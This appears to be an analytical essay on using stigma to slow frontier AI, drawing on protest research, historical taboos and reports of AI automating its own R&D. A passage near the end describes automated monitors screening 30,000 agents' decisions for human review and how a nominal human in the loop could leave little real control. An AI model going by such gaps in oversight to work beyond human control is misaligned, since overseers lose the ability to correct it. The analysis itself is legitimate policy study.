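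Condemning only the work, and not the people who do it, would remove much of the pressure Miller relies on. His chokepoints depend on friends, landlords and investors avoiding anyone linked to AI. He would shun the builders first and later offer redemption to those who expose their former employers. He exempts people who make narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Other critics would also exempt safety staff, but Miller thinks those at AI companies mostly help with public relations.

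Shaming worked in a small way on Coxon, who still owned shares in OpenAI. In November he told an audience at Stanford that his stake was "blood money" but that he liked money. People ridiculed him online, and within days he promised to donate the value of his shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). But he had already called the work reckless and resigned, so the critics only had to hold him to his own principles, and it would be harder to shame someone who thinks the work is good.

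### Radicals, moderates and violence

In October, Pull The Plug activists interrupted a London dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, called such direct action "extremely counterproductive" because companies could use it to portray the whole movement as criminal, and experiments suggest he is partly right.

In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, became less supportive of the movement behind them. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a more radical group affects support for a moderate group with the same cause. About 2,800 people read about fictional groups working on animal rights or climate change. Disruptive tactics by the radical group, but not radical demands alone,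 increased support for the moderate group because it seemed reasonable by comparison.

A study of real protests found a similar but smaller effect. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Researchers surveyed the same 1,415 people before and afterwards, and support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so something else may have caused part of the rise. If AI campaigns work the same way, Pull The Plug's stunts could help PauseAI, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart, which may be hard because they have marched together.

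Violence is riskier than peaceful protest. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that Democrats gained votes in areas near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans. Miller also rejects violence, because activists who use it lose their moral advantage.

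Attacks linked to AI have begun. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat it believed came from someone formerly associated with StopAI, a group that professes nonviolence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and someone else fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for a data centre. In September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at Leiden University, expects more attacks if governments ignore demands for accountability.

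No published poll appears to have measured how these attacks affected opinion. Quinnipiac found Americans about as pessimistic about AI in September as in March, so the attacks in April did not noticeably improve AI's image, though they may have made people think worse of the campaigners. Campaigners also cannot assume that everyone will recoil from violence. Teslo cites a poll in which 17 per cent of American voters approved of the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

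### The campaign against the critics

Supporters of rapid AI development have far more money than the protesters. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to spend on elections. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Meta also set up political groups. Some industry money goes to the other side. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, and an anonymous donor who works in the industry funds Pull The Plug.

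Calling critics of AI "doomers" is an attempt to stigmatize them in turn. If a warning about AI makes someone sound hysterical, cautious people will wait until more people have given it before they repeat it. Campaigners hope to use the same mechanism against those who build AI. Ghaffary notes that others have dismissed such warnings as marketing, or as attempts to obtain rules that favour the biggest companies. That suspicion is fair when applied to a chief executive, but not to Coxon, who left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested.

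Some supporters of AI use moral condemnation too. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths AI could have prevented, had nobody held it back, were "a form of murder". Anyone who accepts this has to weigh lives against lives, and the campaigners start to look guilty. The critics' supporters can be just as harsh. In *AI #165*, Mowshowitz accused OpenAI's lobbying arm of bad faith and described a coordinated campaign against Anthropic that he said was not working. Polls suggest that the industry's message has not won over the public either, but election spending can influence legislators without changing most people's minds.

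### The campaign against landmines

The landmine campaign shows what stigma can do before a treaty exists. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, when armies around the world regarded mines as ordinary equipment. Campaigners focused on the weapon and its victims, many of them farmers and children who had lost limbs long after a war ended. They did not vilify soldiers, and in 1996 fifteen retired American commanders publicly urged President Clinton to support a ban.

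Campaigners against landmines also shamed manufacturers. Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had made mines or parts for them and asked each to stop. By April 1997, 17 had agreed, including the electronics company Motorola, and a similar number had refused. Governments did not sign the mine ban treaty in Ottawa until eight months later, and the United States never signed it, so neither the treaty nor an American commitment to join it can explain why those companies agreed. The number of countries producing anti-personnel mines, once more than 50, fell to about a dozen in the following decades.

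Giving up mines was easy for these companies. Motorola sold electronic components for thousands of purposes and lost almost nothing by keeping them out of mines, whereas Anthropic would have to give up its main product. The mine campaigners also had photographs of injuries as evidence, while opponents of superintelligence rely on forecasts. The campaigners' tactics may still be worth copying. They named a specific object, pressed companies for promises that others could check, and welcomed people who had once used mines.

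The stigma on landmines weakened when governments felt threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland began leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it.

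## Whether stigma could slow frontier AI

Companies stand to gain far more from frontier AI than they did from making parts for landmines, and governments already fear falling behind their rivals. But some of the differences between AI and the historical cases would make a taboo easier to establish.

| | Chemical weapons | Human cloning | Eugenic sterilization | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
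| Bright line | No gas in war | No cloned embryo in a womb | No sterilization without consent | None agreed |
| Who gains | An army in battle | A few would-be parents | Almost nobody | Companies, staff, investors, governments and users |
| How soon | Within hours | In nine months | After generations, if ever | Within months of training a model |
| Stage when the taboo formed | Before gas shells existed, and again after the First World War | Before anyone could do it | After decades of practice | After commercial success, but before superintelligence |
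| Capable builders | Dozens of states | Probably a few laboratories | Any government with surgeons | A handful of companies |
| Visibility of a breach | High in battle, low in a factory | Low if the family keeps quiet | High, because it takes laws and officials | Low until release |
| Harm from one breach | Up to thousands of deaths | A dead or disabled child, and danger to the surrogate | One person's injury | Little, or everyone's death if campaigners are right about superintelligence |

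AI is harder to give up than human cloning, eugenic sterilization or poison gas because so many people gain from it so soon. A cloning clinic would have had only a few rich customers, and governments that sterilized people were waiting for benefits that might never arrive. AI companies also have nothing comparable to sell if they give up better models, whereas armies that gave up gas still had explosives.

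A taboo on AI in general would also be harder to establish because the technology is already in commercial use. Nobody had to give up an income when diplomats banned gas shells or legislators banned cloning. Eugenics was discredited after it had become established, but that took decades and the crimes of the Nazis. Superintelligence, however, does not exist yet, so a taboo on it alone would still come early in its development.

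Campaigners have the advantage that only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, whereas dozens of states could make poison gas. But if campaigners are right about the danger of superintelligence, it would not be enough for nearly all of these companies to hold back. The taboo on gas, by contrast, survived the attacks by Iraq and Syria and probably still spared many people. AI Impacts points out that people who worry about nuclear waste will think two power plants about twice as bad as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, norms and regulations as effective as those on nuclear power would still fail.

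If ten builders each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking a taboo on frontier AI in any year, the chance that none breaks it in 30 years is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, though in practice one breach would tempt or frighten the others into following. But the average wait for the first breach would be about ten years, and researchers might use that time to make frontier AI safer.

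### Lessons from reactors, the climate and vaccines

AI Impacts studied nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials because people held back from each even though it could have created a great deal of value. It estimates that American safety rules made nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. But researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several conventionally tested vaccines.

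AI Impacts thinks social norms were powerful in the nuclear and medical cases because they made people obey regulations. If Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator and medical ethics, it would have risked a fine, its standing among doctors, and perhaps its existence. This suggests that campaigners could try to make it shameful to break AI safety rules, which is a more modest aim than making all AI research shameful, but governments would first have to write rules worth obeying.

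Regulators have their own reasons to be cautious. People blame them if they approve something that goes badly, give them little credit if it goes well, and rarely notice if they block something good. AI Impacts is unsure whether AI regulators would face the same incentives.

Restrictions on using a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as engineers built more of them, but from around 1970 regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn, and plants stayed expensive. Restricting use may slow AI less, because a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it. A stigma on AI products would reduce the company's income but would not necessarily stop that research.

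AI Impacts has doubts about its own cases, the biggest being that the companies involved may not have been very tempted to go ahead. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, and a vaccine maker could not charge for the lives it saved by being early. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their users directly. AI is also no longer a young field, and its vague boundaries make it hard to regulate.

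### Technologies that nobody built

Maas argues that people underestimate how often states and companies hold back from a technology. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but a weapon that is never built gets little mention or leaves no public record. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, and most ended without a bomb.

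There is also a bias in the other direction, because anyone looking for restraint may count technologies that were useless, unaffordable or inferior to something else. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, were expensive as well as dangerous. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to build machines that think and moved the money to more practical computing, apparently more out of disappointment than restraint.

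No one can calculate how far these two biases offset each other. To find out how often restraint succeeds, researchers would need a list of technologies that were feasible and wanted, including those that people built, and no such list seems to exist.

Maas also identifies conditions that have helped a state or company to hold back on its own: a long development period with no products to sell, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. Writing in 2022, he thought these were weak or absent for AI. The public has since become warier, but AI companies now have plenty to sell while development continues.

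Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more general reason for pessimism. *Differential Technology Development* explains that the conjecture covers a civilisation's whole future, and that an individual or small group may be enough to fulfil it. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculating engine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. If the conjecture is true, no taboo can permanently stop superintelligence while research continues.

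Grace replies that incentives are finite. She suspects that people who think about AI risk treat any nonzero pressure as unlimited, and so dismiss a delay because it would not last forever, or a penalty because a company could in principle afford it. Her reply is compatible with the conjecture, which sets no date. Babbage's engine took more than 160 years, and a far shorter delay could matter a great deal to people alive today. But Grace still has to show that disgrace could outweigh these particular incentives, which have grown enormously since she wrote.

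Sandberg's survey of bans is a better guide to how long a delay might last. He finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. He attributes the success of the cloning ban simply to low demand. Bans tend to fail when the technology is cheap and easy to hide, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. Frontier AI's need for enormous data centres favours a ban, but nearly everything else on his list counts against one.

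One of Sandberg's examples supports Miller's idea of chokepoints. In 2006 the United States barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. Some gamblers got around the law, but it kept an online gambling industry aimed at Americans from growing. Every payment company had to refuse, unlike the banks in Operation Choke Point. Sandberg also describes how American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s, partly because computer code crosses borders easily. A trained AI model is also a computer file, so stopping a company from training one would be much easier than recalling a copy.

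### Larger profits and ordinary chips

Critics of the comparison with cloning object that AI pays far more, and much sooner. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that officials do not know that AI will deliver what its promoters promise, only that promoters have made such promises, as they have for other technologies. That was a reasonable answer in 2023, but it is weaker now that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

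A better reply is that most of this money comes from models that already exist. If the companies all stopped developing new models at once, they could keep selling these and lose only the expected profits from the next generation. Investors value those profits, but customers would not immediately miss the new models.

The everyday uses of AI chips need not prevent a taboo on frontier AI. The processors that train AI also run video games and scientific simulations, so a taboo on owning them would be absurd, but chlorine also purifies water, and that doesn't undermine the taboo on using it as a weapon. A rule could cover only very large concentrations of chips. AI companies depend on very few chip makers, and AI Impacts adds that large training runs are expensive and easy to track. Chips are therefore a promising target for law, though their makers have little reason to feel ashamed.

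### Rival states

A taboo in one country may have little effect in another. France is comfortable with nuclear power, but neighbouring Italy banned it despite having access to the same science. If Americans came to see frontier AI as shameful, Chinese engineers might still be proud of it.

AI Impacts argues that stopping a technology in one country can slow it everywhere. Innovation tends to depend on a few cities with the right people, money and institutions, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it does not usually reappear abroad. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023. The regulations responsible were American, but countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but the Russian and Chinese vaccines were less effective.

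This argument applies only partly to AI. China already has capable AI companies and does not need an American cluster to move there. It also builds more nuclear plants than any other country, so old designs have not stopped it from catching up. AI Impacts is more convincing when it says that copying an existing technology is much easier than inventing one. If American companies stopped, their rivals would have no leader to learn from and might advance more slowly.

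Anthropic says that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who leads. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company wants a system that would let laboratories in several countries slow down together and check on each other. Anthropic profits from this reasoning as long as no such system exists. But the history of chemical weapons supports it, because the major powers destroyed their stocks only under a treaty that also bound their rivals. Stigma could help bring about an AI treaty and embarrass governments that broke it.

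Some opponents of a pause fear that a lasting ban would require a worldwide police state to stop people from training powerful AI on personal computers. AI Impacts answers that the United States stopped building nuclear plants without becoming a police state. The historical examples of restraint that AI Impacts gives mostly last about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about whether ordinary institutions could enforce a ban for centuries.

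### Secret work

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons program. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that did civilian research as a cover for developing weapons, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the program. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program's existence.

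The convention had no inspectors, which made cheating easier. Secrecy also weakened the stigma. Neighbours could not shun a scientist for making anthrax if they thought he was making vaccines, and his colleagues were doing the same work. Many of the scientists believed the Americans were cheating too. The taboo made the government hide and deny the program but did not stop it.

A private AI company would find it harder to hide, because it needs customers and investors, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city. But it can keep its best models secret for a while, and the public can hardly condemn a company for building models it doesn't know about. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with unusual access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that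 METR identified three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a company worried about disgrace could give the same reason. If stigma makes companies more secretive, outsiders will find it harder to tell when one has done something that deserves condemnation.

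### Research done by AI

Miller's argument that disgrace would drive away talent depends on AI companies needing a lot of people. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led the work or collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of cases, but it did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

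The figure is imprecise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that AI companies have no standard way to measure AI's share of R&D, and that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky. The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, but not how important that work is. If Claude mostly leads routine tasks, Anthropic may depend on its best researchers as much as ever.

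METR instead looked at benchmark scores, and estimated that Anthropic's had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Ben Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, most of which consisted of assisting human researchers. It understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

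If METR is roughly right, losing staff would slow Anthropic less than Miller expected. Say the company's pace of progress had doubled, and then a fifth of its researchers left in disgust. If progress slowed in proportion, the company would still be advancing at 1.6 times its original pace. The slowdown would be greater if those who left were unusually talented, and smaller if computing power limited progress more than staff did.

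OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey of what the company's researchers would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. This suggests that losing the agents would hurt a team as much as losing a large share of its members, though the question was hypothetical and people might answer differently if they had to name the colleagues who would leave.

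People still matter to AI research because AI does some parts of it better than others. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest tests, which included work that requires judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

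Automation therefore makes companies depend on fewer researchers before it lets them do without researchers entirely. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast, and it slows down whenever one of those people leaves. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where reviewing Claude's code became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it. Campaigners would then need to influence only a few senior researchers instead of thousands of engineers, but those few are probably the most committed and the best paid. If AI could do the whole job, companies would no longer depend on researchers whose friends could shame them.

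Automation also lets a company buy research instead of recruiting people to do it. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents that would have cost a customer $2,400 a day. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, about the salary of a well-paid engineer, though OpenAI's own cost is lower. A company that spends this way depends more on investors and chip makers, but stigma has seldom stopped investors from buying profitable companies.

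### Where to draw the line

A taboo on all AI would be simple to state, but it would cover spam filters and translation apps as well as superintelligence. More than a billion people would have to feel ashamed of something they do every week. Such a taboo would probably collapse before it affected the companies that train frontier models.

A limit on the computing used in training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would not affect those people. But few people will feel disgust at a number of arithmetic operations. The limit would also become less protective as methods improved. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 100 times the legal limit could be trained within it about four and a half years later. AI Impacts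 expects such progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Legislators could also lower the limit over time, but a limit that keeps changing is a poor basis for a taboo.

A taboo against building superintelligence is easier to care about because it would still allow chatbots, and nobody yet earns money from superintelligence. But every company could say its next model would fall short of superintelligence.

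A taboo on self-improving systems would apply earlier. It would forbid letting AI design its own successors without people, which many would find alarming even if they knew nothing about how AI is trained. Anthropic measures automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. The top of the scale could serve as a clear line, much as implanting a cloned embryo in a womb does for cloning.

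But a company could approach that line while keeping a person nominally in charge. Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 AI agents at any one time in August. Automated systems checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. If that counts as having a human in the loop, a company could satisfy the rule without giving people much control.

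Anthropic's own rules show how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed a line of this kind. They include a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying they appeared to have passed the line for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Experts with months of access to private data could only call a breach plausible, so the public could hardly be sure enough to shame anyone for it.

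The best option may be to combine a simple moral prohibition with a technical limit that the public does not need to understand. In many countries, people condemn drunk drivers, and the law sets a blood-alcohol limit that police can measure even though bystanders cannot see whether a driver has exceeded it. Campaigners could similarly condemn building superintelligence while the law limits the computing power used in training. However, drunk drivers killed many people before most of the public took the offence seriously, whereas campaigners against superintelligence hope to succeed without any deaths.

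### Years or decades

Past taboos took anywhere from weeks to decades to form. Governments condemned human cloning within weeks of hearing about Dolly the sheep, and the landmine campaign won a treaty in about five years. Tobacco took decades to fall into disgrace, and governments banned the use of poison gas decades before they banned its production. In the two quick successes, people had to give up only things that few of them wanted or needed.

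Some forecasts leave very little time for stigma to slow frontier AI. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Todd's estimate extends a trend measured over a few months, and OpenAI has good reason to set an ambitious target.

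The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts are badly wrong. He says they rely on tests with clear answers, whereas data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research. He also finds that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because he thinks the company has not released enough detail. In a late 2023 survey, AI researchers as a group gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047.

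The movement against superintelligence started to organise protests in 2023. If the fastest forecasts are right, it will have had about five years to build a stigma, which was enough for landmines but far too little for tobacco. A disaster could speed this up, though OpenAI's hacking incident barely changed the polls. If the researchers surveyed in 2023 are right, the movement will have had 24 years. In that time, a generation of engineers could grow up thinking the work disgraceful, but AI companies could also win over most of the people whose disapproval would matter to those engineers.
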